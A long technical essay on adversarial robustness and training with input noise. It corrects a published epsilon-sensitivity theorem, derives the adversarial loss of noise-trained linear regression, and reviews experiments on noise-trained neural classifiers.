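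A limiting case shows that c = 2 cannot be right. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error equal to the variance of y, which is 1.1 in the running example. The best fit to noisy inputs can never do worse, since it could set its coefficients to zero. But with c = 2, the residual variance approaches 2.1 as the noise grows. The version of the paper that Deng and colleagues published at ICML in 2020 has the same factor of 2.

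The derivation also relies on the shape of the distributions. Theorem 5.2 contains the square of the mean absolute residual, (E|η|)², and the proof of Theorem 5.4 replaces it with the variance. This replacement leaves the ratio unchanged if the residuals with and without noise have distributions of the same shape, as they do when the inputs and the label noise are Gaussian. Gaussian data also ensure that the sign of the new residual is unrelated to the noisy inputs.

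Neither assumption is necessary for the attacker that Bartl and colleagues study. With that attacker, the cost depends on the mean squared residual itself. For any uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the same substitution gives exactly (1 + t + St)/(1 + t)² to leading order.

### Light noise raises the cost

After the theorem, Deng and colleagues correctly remark that the noisy model has the lower ε-sensitivity "when σ_r is large", and that its sensitivity falls further as the noise grows. In their conclusion, they omit the condition that σ_r is large and write that adding noise to the inputs during training would help reduce the sensitivity.

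How large the noise must be depends on S. At t = 0 the ratio is 1 and its slope is cS − 1, so a little noise raises the ε-sensitivity whenever cS exceeds 1. The ratio then climbs to a peak of (1 + cS)²/(4cS) at

t = (cS − 1)/(cS + 1)

and returns to 1 only at t = cS − 1. With the corrected c = 1, light noise raises the cost if S is above 1, which means that the inputs explain more than half of the variance in the label. The factor of 2 exaggerates the rise but does not create it. The formula as published implies a rise for every S above 0.5.

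In the running example S is 10, and the ratio behaves as follows. The residual variance is the error on noisy inputs.

| Noise ratio t | Shrinkage factor k | Residual variance | Ratio of ε-sensitivities (c = 1) | Same ratio as published (c = 2) | Squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.30 |
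| 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

Training noise has two opposing effects on how far adversarial training shifts the coefficients. It makes the residuals larger, which gives an attacker more error to amplify and increases the shift. It also makes the inputs vary more, so the loss curves more sharply around its minimum, which reduces the shift. At t = 0.25, the residual variance triples while the input variance rises by a quarter, so the ratio of residual variance to input variance grows by a factor of 3/1.25 = 2.4.

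The residual variance cannot exceed 1.1, the variance of y, which is only eleven times its starting value. The input variance can grow without limit, so the ratio always falls eventually as the noise increases.

The ratio returns to 1 at t = S − 1, where the shrinkage factor is 1/S. In the running example, this requires noise with three times the standard deviation of the inputs, which shrinks the coefficients to a tenth of their proper size. The squared error on clean inputs is then 0.91, not much better than the 1.1 of a model that always predicts zero. At t = 20, the ε-sensitivity is half its original value mainly because the coefficients are already so small that adversarial training can barely change them.

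The claim is more accurate for data that are hard to predict. With S = 2, the ratio peaks at only 1.125 and returns to 1 when the noise is as large as the inputs. With S = 0.5, the regression explains a third of the variance in its labels, and training noise of any size lowers the ε-sensitivity. The ratio falls from the start, to 0.88 at t = 0.25 and 0.63 at t = 1.

Light noise is not necessarily harmful in itself. At t = 0.25 in the running example, output sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.8, so an attacker can move the predictions less, but ε-sensitivity more than doubles. The measures diverge because ε-sensitivity depends on how wrong the model is, whereas output sensitivity depends only on its coefficients.

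ε-sensitivity also leaves out what the noise itself costs, since it compares two models that were both fitted to noisy inputs. That cost is usually the larger one. At t = 0.25 the noise raises the squared error on clean inputs by 0.04, whereas adversarial training with r = 0.1 raises the error on noisy inputs by only about 0.0015. An engineer who chose a noise level by its ε-sensitivity alone would therefore ignore most of the accuracy at stake.

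### How large the attack is, and where the loss is measured

The ratio also depends on two easily missed choices in the proof. The alternatives below are derived here from the paper's definitions; Deng and colleagues do not work them out.

Their definition sets the attack radius to ε times the average length of the inputs. Noise makes the inputs longer, by a factor of √(1 + t) if they are Gaussian, but the proof keeps the length of the clean inputs for both models. Suppose that the radius grew with the noisy inputs instead. The ε-sensitivity is proportional to the square of the radius, so the ratio gains a factor of 1 + t and becomes

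(1 + t + St)/(1 + t) = 1 + St/(1 + t).

This is never below 1. In the running example it rises from 3 at t = 0.25 to 10 at t = 9 and levels off at 11, so any amount of training noise increases the cost. The entire benefit attributed to noise in Theorem 5.4 therefore comes from holding the radius fixed while the inputs spread out. A fixed radius is more sensible for a real attack, because adding noise to the training set does not make the attacker stronger. But with a fixed radius, the relative budget ε no longer means the same thing for the two models. At t = 9, the attack is about a third as large relative to the inputs as it is without noise.

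The other choice is which data to measure the loss on. Deng and colleagues describe sensitivity in their abstract as a change in prediction loss on natural data, but in their proof they use (σ_x² + σ_r²)I as the Hessian for the noisy model, which is the Hessian of the loss on noisy inputs. That would suit a model that also receives noisy inputs at test time, but a model with noise only during training receives clean inputs then.

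On clean inputs the quadratic approximation fails, because kβ is not the minimum of the clean loss. The noise has already moved the coefficients from β towards zero, and adversarial training pushes them further the same way. Let s = r·E|η̃|/(σ_x² + σ_r²) be the length of that further push, where η̃ is the residual on noisy inputs. The clean loss then rises by approximately

2σ_x²(1 − k)‖β‖s + σ_x²s².

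The first term is proportional to s, and so to ε. Without training noise, k = 1 and the term disappears, so the cost is quadratic for a model fitted to clean inputs. With any training noise, the term is nonzero and dominates for small attacks.

In the running example with t = 0.25 and r = 0.1, minimising the adversarial loss exactly raises the clean squared error by 0.016, about 20 times the rise of 0.0008 without training noise. This ratio grows as the attack shrinks. At r = 0.01, the approximate formulas give a rise more than 200 times as large with noise as without it. Light training noise therefore amplifies the rise in clean error from adversarial training by much more than the factor of 2.4 suggests. For small enough attacks, it does so even when S is below 1, where the corrected ratio falls from the start.

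The increase is steep partly because each further reduction in the length of the coefficients lowers accuracy more than the one before. Once noise has shortened the coefficients by a fifth, shortening them by another few per cent lowers accuracy considerably, whatever method is used.

Bartl and colleagues find a first-order term of the same kind when they fit a robust model to a finite sample and measure its loss on the whole population. The ordinary fit to a sample also does not minimize the population loss. Its coefficients may be too long or too short, so the term can have either sign, and adversarial training can lower the loss on new data by correcting an overfitted model. With training noise and unlimited data, the coefficients are already too short, so shortening them further always adds to the clean loss.

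The same issue affects the version of ε-sensitivity that Deng and colleagues define for real datasets, which uses one set of examples for training and another for evaluation. They keep only the quadratic term in ε, but parameters fitted to the training set do not exactly minimise the loss on the evaluation set, so there is also a linear term. This term is small when there are many examples, but at any fixed sample size it exceeds the quadratic term once ε is small enough.

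### The numerical checks

Deng and colleagues tested the adversarial influence function on simulated data. They drew 500 examples with two independent standard normal inputs, generated labels from y = 2x₁ − 3.4x₂ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and fitted a linear regression. They then trained the model adversarially, using an attack refined in small steps, for values of ε between about 0.04 and 0.12. For each ε, they compared the actual shift in the coefficients, divided by ε, with the predicted derivative, and the measured ε-sensitivity, divided by ε², with its quadratic approximation.

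Both differences shrank as ε fell, as the theory predicts. The authors did not test ε closer to zero because the search never finds the exact optimum, and dividing its small errors by a tiny ε would make them look large. Their comparison for ε-sensitivity, as written, omits the factor of ½ in the quadratic approximation. The whole term is only about 0.01 on these data, so the omission would be hard to see.

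The experiment supports the approximation for small attacks on a well-behaved regression. None of the paper's three experiments tests Theorem 5.4, because none adds noise to the training inputs. In one of the other two, ε-sensitivity tended to fall as inputs were added to a model with squared terms. The other applied the influence function to MNIST images, using the neural tangent kernel to mimic a very wide two-layer network. The gap between prediction and measurement again narrowed as ε shrank, but it stayed larger than in the linear regression, which the authors attribute to the high dimension of the images.

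The simulated regression would have been an informative test of training noise. Its coefficients have a squared length of 15.56 and its label noise has a variance of 0.01, so S is about 1,556. By the corrected formula, noise with a tenth of the inputs' standard deviation would multiply the ε-sensitivity by about 16 for small attacks. This factor would peak near 390 when the noise and the inputs had about the same standard deviation, and would fall back to 1 only when the noise had 39 times the inputs' standard deviation.

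## Choosing the noise level in regression

ε-sensitivity leaves out the error that the noise itself adds, so the loss the engineer cares about is a better guide to how much noise to add. If nobody will attack the model, that loss is the expected squared error on new, clean inputs. Otherwise, it is the adversarial loss at the attack radius the engineer expects. Each loss has its own best noise level.

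### Bias and variance on clean inputs

The expected squared error of a fitted model has three parts. Label noise contributes σ_ξ², which no model can remove. Squared bias is the error of the average model over all the training sets the engineer might have collected. Variance is the extra error from the coefficients differing between training sets.

Suppose that the n training inputs have a sample covariance of exactly σ_x²I, which requires at least as many examples as inputs. Training noise, averaged over its draws, acts as a ridge penalty of λ = nσ_r². Putting y = Xβ + ξ into the ridge solution then gives

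θ = kβ + (k/(nσ_x²))·Xᵀξ, with k = 1/(1 + t).

The average model is kβ. The term with ξ has mean zero and a variance of k²σ_ξ²/(nσ_x²) in each of the d coordinates. On a new input, the expected squared error is therefore

σ_ξ² + (1 − k)²σ_x²‖β‖² + k²σ_ξ²·d/n.

Training noise increases the squared bias, (1 − k)²σ_x²‖β‖², and reduces the variance, k²σ_ξ²d/n. For small t the bias term grows only as t², while the variance falls in proportion to t, so a little noise always helps on a finite dataset. The sum is smallest at

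t = d/(nS).

In the running example (S = 10, σ_ξ² = 0.1) with 50 inputs and 100 examples, the best noise ratio is t = 0.5/10 = 0.05. It lowers the variance from 0.050 to 0.045 and adds a squared bias of 0.002, so the total error falls from 0.150 to 0.148. Raising the ratio to t = 0.25 lowers the variance to 0.032 but increases the squared bias to 0.040, which brings the total error to 0.172.

The gain is larger with real samples, whose inputs are never perfectly uncorrelated. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) derive the bias and variance of ridge regression for random Gaussian inputs, in the limit where d and n grow in proportion. In the running example, when d is half of n, their formula gives a total error of 0.200 without added noise. The best noise ratio is still 0.05, which lowers the error to 0.184.

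The best ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows. With unlimited data there is no variance left to reduce, so any training noise only increases the error on clean inputs.

### The adversarial loss of a linear model

An attack changes this. The worst squared error within radius r is (|y − θ·x| + r‖θ‖)², so the adversarial loss is

V + 2r‖θ‖·E|y − θ·x| + r²‖θ‖²,

where V is the expected squared error on clean inputs. If the inputs and the label noise are Gaussian, the residual y − θ·x is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance V, and its mean absolute value is √(2V/π). The loss becomes

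V + 2r‖θ‖√(2V/π) + r²‖θ‖².

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani prove this formula in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. With unlimited data, training noise gives ‖θ‖ = k‖β‖ and V = σ_ξ² + (1 − k)²σ_x²‖β‖². In the running example, an attack of radius 0.5 produces these values:

| Noise ratio t | Output sensitivity | Squared error on clean inputs | Adversarial loss at r = 0.5 | ε-sensitivity relative to no noise |
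|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.602 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.108 | 0.554 | 1.7 |
| 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.135 | 0.539 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.211 | 0.567 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.649 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.989 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.007 | 1.046 | 0.5 |

The adversarial loss falls by about a tenth to its minimum near t = 0.23, then returns to its starting value by about t = 0.7. Beyond that point, the model would have been safer under this attack with no noise.

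This trade-off resembles the one between bias and variance. In both, noise adds the same squared bias and reduces a term that depends on the length of the coefficient vector. The variance k²σ_ξ²d/n and the attack term k²r²‖β‖² shrink by the same factor, but more data removes the variance and leaves the attack term unchanged. So if the labels contain some noise, some training noise lowers the adversarial loss for any attack radius above zero, even with unlimited data.

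Output sensitivity falls throughout the table as noise increases, so minimizing it alone would mean adding as much noise as possible. ε-sensitivity is a worse guide. Using it to choose the noise level would mean rejecting the best one in the table and accepting t = 20, where the adversarial loss of 1.046 is only slightly better than the 1.1 of a model that always predicts zero.

### An attacker who cannot see the label

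The formula assumes that the attacker knows the label of every example, including its noise. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) instead assumes an attacker who has no access to the future label, which is more realistic for a model that forecasts something. This attacker may know β·x but cannot know ξ. For a linear model, the loss is then

σ_ξ² + E(|(β − θ)·x| + r‖θ‖)².

In the running example with r = 0.5, this is 0.35 without training noise. It rises to 0.42 at t = 0.23, the best noise level against an attacker who sees the labels. The attacker can no longer add to errors caused by label noise, and without training noise the fitted model has no other errors. Training noise shrinks the model and so biases its predictions, and the attacker can push each prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong.

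Solving for the best k shows that, with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance and unlimited data, training noise can lower the loss only if r exceeds √(2/π)·σ_x, or about 0.8σ_x. For smaller attacks, the whole benefit in the table comes from assuming that the attacker knows the labels. Training noise still limits how far an attacker can move a prediction, which may be what matters if the attacker wants a higher credit score, accurate or not.

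The rest of this section uses the standard definition, in which the attacker does know the labels.

### Matching adversarial training

With unlimited data, adversarial training finds the linear model with the lowest adversarial loss, because it minimises that loss directly. Training with noise can only shrink the coefficients in one particular way, but for Gaussian data this is enough to reach the same loss with the right noise level.

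Let the inputs have any covariance matrix Σ, so that V = σ_ξ² + (θ − β)ᵀΣ(θ − β), and write c for √(2/π). Setting the gradient of the adversarial loss to zero and dividing by 2 gives

(1 + rc‖θ‖/√V)·Σ(θ − β) + (r² + rc√V/‖θ‖)·θ = 0.

Dividing by the first bracket and rearranging gives

θ = (Σ + sI)⁻¹Σβ, with s = (r² + rc√V/‖θ‖)/(1 + rc‖θ‖/√V).

Training with noise of variance s gives this same solution, so setting σ_r² = s produces exactly the adversarially trained model, even when the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances. Because V and ‖θ‖ both depend on s, we find s by starting with a guess, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next value of s until it stops changing. In the running example with r = 0.5, s converges to 0.228.

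The penalty depends on the attack radius and on the size of the residual relative to the coefficients. Applied to the running example at other radii, the same calculation gives:

| Attack radius r | Best noise ratio t | Standard deviation of the noise | Adversarial loss without noise | Adversarial loss with the best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.29 | 0.289 | 0.279 |
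| 0.5 | 0.228 | 0.48 | 0.602 | 0.539 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.50 | 1.605 | 1.048 |

For small attacks, the best ratio is approximately 0.8·(r/σ_x)/√S. The noise variance therefore grows in proportion to r, so an attack a hundred times smaller needs noise with a tenth of the standard deviation. Setting the standard deviation equal to the attack radius happens to work well here at r = 0.5 but gives too little noise for weaker attacks. Under the formula, noisier labels also require more training noise.

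At r = 0.1, the best noise level lowers the adversarial loss by less than one per cent, because most of that loss comes from label noise and from the attack's effect on a model that is already nearly optimal. At r = 1 the gain is large, but the loss of 1.048 is close to the 1.1 of a model that ignores its inputs. Training noise is most useful at radii between these two.

In this example, adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero when the radius exceeds about 1.2. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this threshold for a real dataset is ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the labels' absolute values. An engineer can compute it before fitting a model.

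Javanmard and colleagues also study the trade-off between clean and adversarial loss by minimising a weighted sum of the two, for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance. For every choice of weights, the best coefficient vector is β divided by some number above 1 (or equal to 1 if the adversarial loss has no weight). Training noise divides β by 1 + t, so varying t produces every optimal compromise between the two losses, and with unlimited data no other way of fitting a linear model can improve on them.

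Sabelli (2026) obtains the same expression for s in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, which studies how adversarial training proceeds. The paper considers stochastic gradient descent (which adjusts the coefficients after each example) with a new Gaussian example at every step and a large number of inputs. The paper shows that each step behaves like a step of ridge regression whose penalty and learning rate change during training. If the ratio ‖θ‖/√V approaches a constant, the coefficients converge to a ridge solution.

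The penalty is heavier while the coefficients are still short. In the running example with r = 0.5, s is about 3.9 when the coefficients have a tenth of their proper length, compared with 0.228 at the end of training. Training noise of fixed variance applies the same penalty throughout. The two methods can reach the same model, but they may give different models if training stops early.

### Small datasets and more inputs than examples

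The exact match depends on Gaussian residuals and unlimited data. On a finite dataset, the average absolute residual has a kink wherever a residual is zero, and minimising it can give a solution that no ridge penalty reproduces.

Ribeiro and colleagues identify one case in which adversarial training still matches ridge regression. Suppose that all labels are positive, every input averages zero over the training set, and the coefficients are short enough that no prediction can exceed its label. Every residual is then positive, so the average absolute residual equals the average label, whatever the coefficients. The attack therefore adds terms to the average squared error that depend only on ‖θ‖, and the solution is a ridge solution for some penalty. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, they find that the result holds approximately without the other conditions, which explains why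 the two methods gave similar coefficients on their diabetes data.

Adversarial training also reduces variance on clean inputs, much as training noise does. Javanmard and colleagues derive its clean and adversarial losses for standard Gaussian inputs in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of inputs d grow in proportion, and they check the results in simulations with S = 1. With fewer examples than inputs, training against small or moderate attacks lowered the error on clean data. The benefit weakened as the dataset grew, and with ten times as many examples as inputs, the clean error was almost flat for small attack radii and then rose quickly. This fits the rule t = d/(nS), under which the best amount of shrinkage for clean data falls as n grows.

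They also find that the clean error peaks when a model has about as many inputs as examples, then falls again as the number of inputs grows, a pattern called double descent. Training against a stronger attack moves the peak towards models with more inputs per example.

The two methods differ most when inputs outnumber examples and many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training picks the shortest of these vectors for every attack radius up to a threshold, which they give in closed form, so increasing the radius below that threshold does not change the model. Ridge regression, which is equivalent to training with input noise averaged over its draws, approaches the same vector only as its penalty goes to zero, so noise of any size stops the model from fitting the data perfectly. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs,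 adversarial training jumped to a perfect fit as the radius fell below the threshold, while the training error of ridge regression declined smoothly.

They explain the jump with a single training example, an input x of length 1 with label 1. If the model predicts a for this input, the shortest coefficient vector that gives that prediction is ax. Adversarial training minimises |1 − a| + r|a|. Lowering a slightly from 1 raises the first term by the size of the change and lowers the second by r times as much, so the best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit, when r is below 1, and a = 0 when r is above 1. Training with noise minimises (1 − a)² + σ_r²a², which gives a = 1/(1 + σ_r²), so a moves gradually from 1 towards 0 as σ_r grows.

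A perfect fit to the training data is often not the most robust choice. Donhauser and colleagues compare it with ridge regression on Gaussian inputs, using 1,000 examples in their simulations and an attack radius of 0.4. A positive ridge penalty lowered the adversarial loss even when input features far outnumbered examples and the labels had no noise, so the gain can't come only from reducing the variance caused by label noise.

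They trace it to the direction of the errors. With too few examples, the fitted vector's component along β is too short, and it also has components at right angles to β that should be zero. A ridge penalty shortens the component along β further, but in strongly overparameterised models it shrinks the perpendicular components faster. Clean loss counts both errors equally, and perfect fitting is still best for noise-free labels. Loss under attack gives more weight to the perpendicular components because the attack exploits them.

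Their attacker may move an input only at right angles to β, so that the true answer does not change. This is narrower than the l2 attack elsewhere in this section. With unlimited data and equal input variances, the fitted vector has no component at right angles to β, so this attacker cannot change the prediction and a ridge penalty only adds bias.

Donhauser and colleagues also say that ordinary adversarial training prevents a linear regression from fitting its data perfectly, much as a ridge penalty does. The later theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues shows that this is true only when the training radius is above their threshold. In the running example with 200 inputs, 100 examples and an unrestricted attack of radius 0.25, the threshold is roughly 0.35, so adversarial training at the attack's own radius returns the shortest perfect fit. Using the formulas of Donhauser and colleagues for the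 clean error and the coefficient length, the adversarial loss of this fit on new data is about 1.00. Training noise with t ≈ 0.65 does better, with a loss of about 0.89. Neither result is good, since always predicting zero gives 1.1.

An engineer could close this gap by training against a stronger attack than the one expected. In experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best training radius was not always the test radius. Both methods therefore have a setting to tune on finite data, and the formulas for unlimited data give only a starting point.

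Tuning the noise level takes little compute for a linear model. The engineer fits a ridge regression for each candidate level, averages (|y − θ·x| + r‖θ‖)² over held-out examples, and picks the level with the lowest average. This formula gives the exact worst-case squared error for each example under l2 attacks of size up to r, so there is no need to search for attacks.

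## Training noise in neural networks

Training noise adds σ_r²‖θ‖² to the squared loss of a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere. A neural network's slope varies with the input, so small training noise penalises the slope around each training input. The noise also makes the loss depend on the network's curvature.

### The penalty from small noise

Let f(x) be the output of a network that predicts one number, and y the correct answer for x. For a small noise vector e, a Taylor expansion gives

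f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f + ½eᵀ(∇²f)e,

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each input, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at x. Subtracting y, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in e gives

(f − y)² + 2(f − y)(e·∇f) + (e·∇f)² + (f − y)·eᵀ(∇²f)e.

The noise has mean zero, so the second term averages to zero. The noise coordinates are independent with variance σ_r², so the average squared error is

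(f − y)² + σ_r²‖∇f‖² + σ_r²(f − y)Δf,

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. Averaged over the data, training noise thus adds a gradient penalty, σ_r²E‖∇f‖², and a curvature term, σ_r²E[(f − y)Δf]. A linear model has ∇f = θ and Δf = 0, which leaves the ridge penalty.

The standard reference for this result is Bishop (1995), *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, in which Bishop credits Webb with an earlier derivation. Bishop's formula for squared loss has an incorrect extra factor of ½ on the curvature term, but his formula for classification is correct.

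The curvature term has no lower bound, so it is unsafe to minimise the expanded loss directly. Bishop argues that the term becomes negligible if the noise is small, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible, because the best function then returns almost exactly the average label at each input. The error f − y therefore averages to nearly zero at every input, even if individual labels are noisy, and so does the curvature term. If the network is too small to reach the average label, it makes systematic errors and the term remains.

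The curvature term affects which function minimises the loss, so Bishop is not quite right to conclude otherwise. The term is zero when f equals the average label, but it changes when f moves away. Suppose that a single input variable is spread evenly over a long interval, the correct output is sin x, and σ_r = 0.5. The best function under noise is sin x multiplied by exp(−σ_r²/2) ≈ 0.88. The gradient penalty and curvature term together give an amplitude of 0.875, but the gradient penalty alone gives 0.80. With very small noise, leaving out the curvature term doubles the predicted shrinkage in amplitude. The gradient penalty is still a good guide to which functions training noise discourages, but it overestimates how much the noise smooths curved functions.

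### What fails at large noise

With σ_r = 2 in the same example, the two terms together give an amplitude of −1, an upside-down wave, but the true amplitude is 0.14. The expansion is inaccurate here because sin x bends several times within the range of the noise.

*An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effect of input noise of any size. The network in effect learns a blurred target, the convolution of the true target with the noise density. This is exact when the inputs are evenly spread. Otherwise, the best output for a noisy input is the average label of all the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. The blurring removes fine detail first. At σ_r = 0.5, sin x keeps 88 per cent of its amplitude, while sin 4x keeps only 14 per cent.

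In classification, training noise blurs neighbouring classes together. In *Whiteout*, Li and Liu warn that noise larger than the input's own variation can cause underfitting and biased predictions, and they advise staying below that level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that training noise typically makes classes less separable, although competitive smoothed classifiers usually rely on it. Reed and colleagues note that training also takes longer, because the network needs many more noisy examples to average out the noise.

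When there are many inputs, noise that looks slight at every pixel can still be too large for the Taylor expansion, because the curvature term sums the second derivatives over all d inputs and the noise vector has a length of about σ_r√d. Many networks also use ReLUs, units that output either zero or their own input. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and their slope changes only at the boundaries between pieces. An expansion at a single point misses the boundaries that the noise crosses.

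Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, tested how much of the noise's effect a gradient penalty captures. They added noise to the input and to every later layer except the output, which produces one gradient penalty per layer, and compared the sum of these penalties with the rest of the noise's effect, including the curvature term. In six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the total penalty was larger than the remainder at the start of training and stayed larger for the first hundred steps. They also trained networks with the penalty instead of noise. On photographs of house numbers, the test loss changed during training in much the same way as with noise of variance 0.1.

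These results support the gradient penalty as an approximation, although a remainder can matter even when it is smaller than the penalty. Camuto and colleagues also show that the penalty is largest for rapidly varying functions, as in the sine example. When they trained networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves, the networks trained with noise learned smoother functions than those trained without it.

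### Classifiers and confidence

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For two classes, let p be the probability of one class and a = log(p/(1 − p)) its score. Under the same conditions as before, Bishop's penalty for this loss can be written as

½σ_r²·E[p(1 − p)‖∇a‖²].

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the network is 99 per cent confident. Noise therefore penalises steep scores mainly at inputs the network classifies with low confidence. The penalty is small for confident predictions, even if an attacker can change them.

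Doubling every score leaves the boundary between the classes where it was, because the score there is zero, so the shortest successful attack on any image is unchanged. But for an image that the network classifies with 99 per cent confidence, the penalty falls by a factor of about 24. A network can therefore reduce the effect of noise on such images by becoming more confident, without becoming any harder to attack. It can only do this to a limited extent, because larger scores raise the loss on images that it gets wrong.

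### Random directions and the worst direction

If a classifier's score is linear near a given image, with gradient g, then an attack of length r along g changes the score by r‖g‖. A random vector of length r in d input dimensions has a component along g of only about r/√d, so it changes the score by about r‖g‖/√d. The random vector must therefore be about √d times as long as the attack to change the score by the same amount.

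A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so its dimension is d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55. If an attack of length 0.5 can change the label, a random change needs a length of about 28 to do the same.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this relationship for linear classifiers, with wide bounds for a single random direction. For two classes and d = 3,072, their bounds imply that a change in a random direction must be between about 17 and 1,800 times as long as the attack to reach the boundary, with a probability of at least 70 per cent. The upper bound is high because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away. Direct calculation gives a median of about 82 times.

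Their result extends to neural networks if the boundary between classes is flat enough. For a random direction, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the length of the shortest attack, or more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. A further constant in the theorem makes the requirement stricter. They report that the estimates were nevertheless very accurate for the image networks they tested.

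Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack. For d = 3,072 and m = 31, that is about 10 times as long, so even a small amount of choice removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against random noise.

Training noise is a weak defence because it rarely carries an image across the decision boundary. Suppose that every training image lies 0.5 from a flat boundary and the noise has standard deviation σ_r = 0.1. The noise crosses the boundary only when its component in that direction exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Two hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would produce about three mistakes, so the noise would do little to move the boundary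 further away.

Training with noise works better in linear regression than in a flexible network. The squared loss in linear regression responds to every change in the prediction, and averaging it over the noise adds an exact penalty on the whole coefficient vector. A flexible network is trained on only a limited number of noise draws around each image. A hundred draws cover at most a hundred of the 3,072 independent input directions, so the network may remain sensitive to changes in the others.

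Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise have a common cause. Training noise can still be a weak defence because, with a flat boundary, errors under noise must become extremely rare before the shortest attack gets much longer. If a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. Reducing that error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, increases the distance only to 0.37.

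Heavier noise is more effective if the network can still classify the images. For a flat boundary, an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.25 means the boundary is 0.58 away. But the network must then recognise CIFAR-10 images after a random change about 14 units long. Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers also test adversarial defences on ordinary corruptions, using benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. The flat-boundary calculation shows why good results on such a test do not establish robustness to attack.

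### Experiments with noise-trained networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran an early comparison of training noise with adversarial training. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used a stronger attack, while Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, studied a regression task. Their designs differ in ways that affect what each result can show:

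| Experiment | Task | Noise on training inputs | Noise at prediction | Measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Classify handwritten digits (MNIST) | Up to 0.25 per pixel, not Gaussian | No | Error under a one-step attack of 0.25 per pixel |
| Preble and colleagues | Classify small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Gaussian, including σ = 0.25 and 0.45 | Yes | Accuracy under AutoPGD, a many-step attack |
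| Avrutskiy | Locate the corners of a cube from its image | Gaussian, σ from 0.005 to 0.17 | No | Worst rate of error growth, calculated from gradients |

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked each image by changing every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raised the loss. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the attacked images. The error rate was 90.4 per cent after training with uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and 86.2 per cent after training with exactly 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

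Randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel differs from the attack only in the sign of each change, so comparing the two isolates the effect of choosing the signs. Before any clipping, both have an l2 length of 7, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and 0.25 × √784 = 7. Training with random signs barely helped, while training with signs chosen to increase the model's error removed most of the errors.

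Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise often leaves an example no harder to classify, or even makes it easier. They describe adversarial training as a search for hard examples among noisy inputs.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The attack takes a single step, and the adversarially trained network had trained against the same kind, so 17.9 per cent probably understates its error under a stronger attack. The noise-trained networks failed even under this weak attack. The attack also limits the change to each pixel rather than the l2 length of the whole perturbation, and the noise was not Gaussian, so the numbers do not apply directly to Gaussian noise and l2 attacks.

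Preble and colleagues tested Gaussian noise against AutoPGD, an attack that takes many small steps and adjusts their size. Input noise with σ = 0.45 made the network about as robust to weak and moderate attacks as the noise they designed for its hidden layers. The designed noise did better against strong attacks. But they added input noise during evaluation as well as training, so the result does not show what training noise achieves alone. Noise at evaluation can also send a gradient-based attack in the wrong direction, because the gradient changes with each draw of noise.

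Their hidden-layer experiments tested whether the direction of the noise matters. They measured how attacks changed the activity in a layer, then added noise that varied most in the same directions. At an attack strength of 0.10, this noise gave 54 per cent accuracy when added to the second layer, compared with 26 per cent for noise of the same total variance spread equally over all directions. In the first layer, the accuracies were 49 and 50 per cent respectively. Matching the noise to the attack can therefore help considerably, but the benefit depends on which layer receives the noise.

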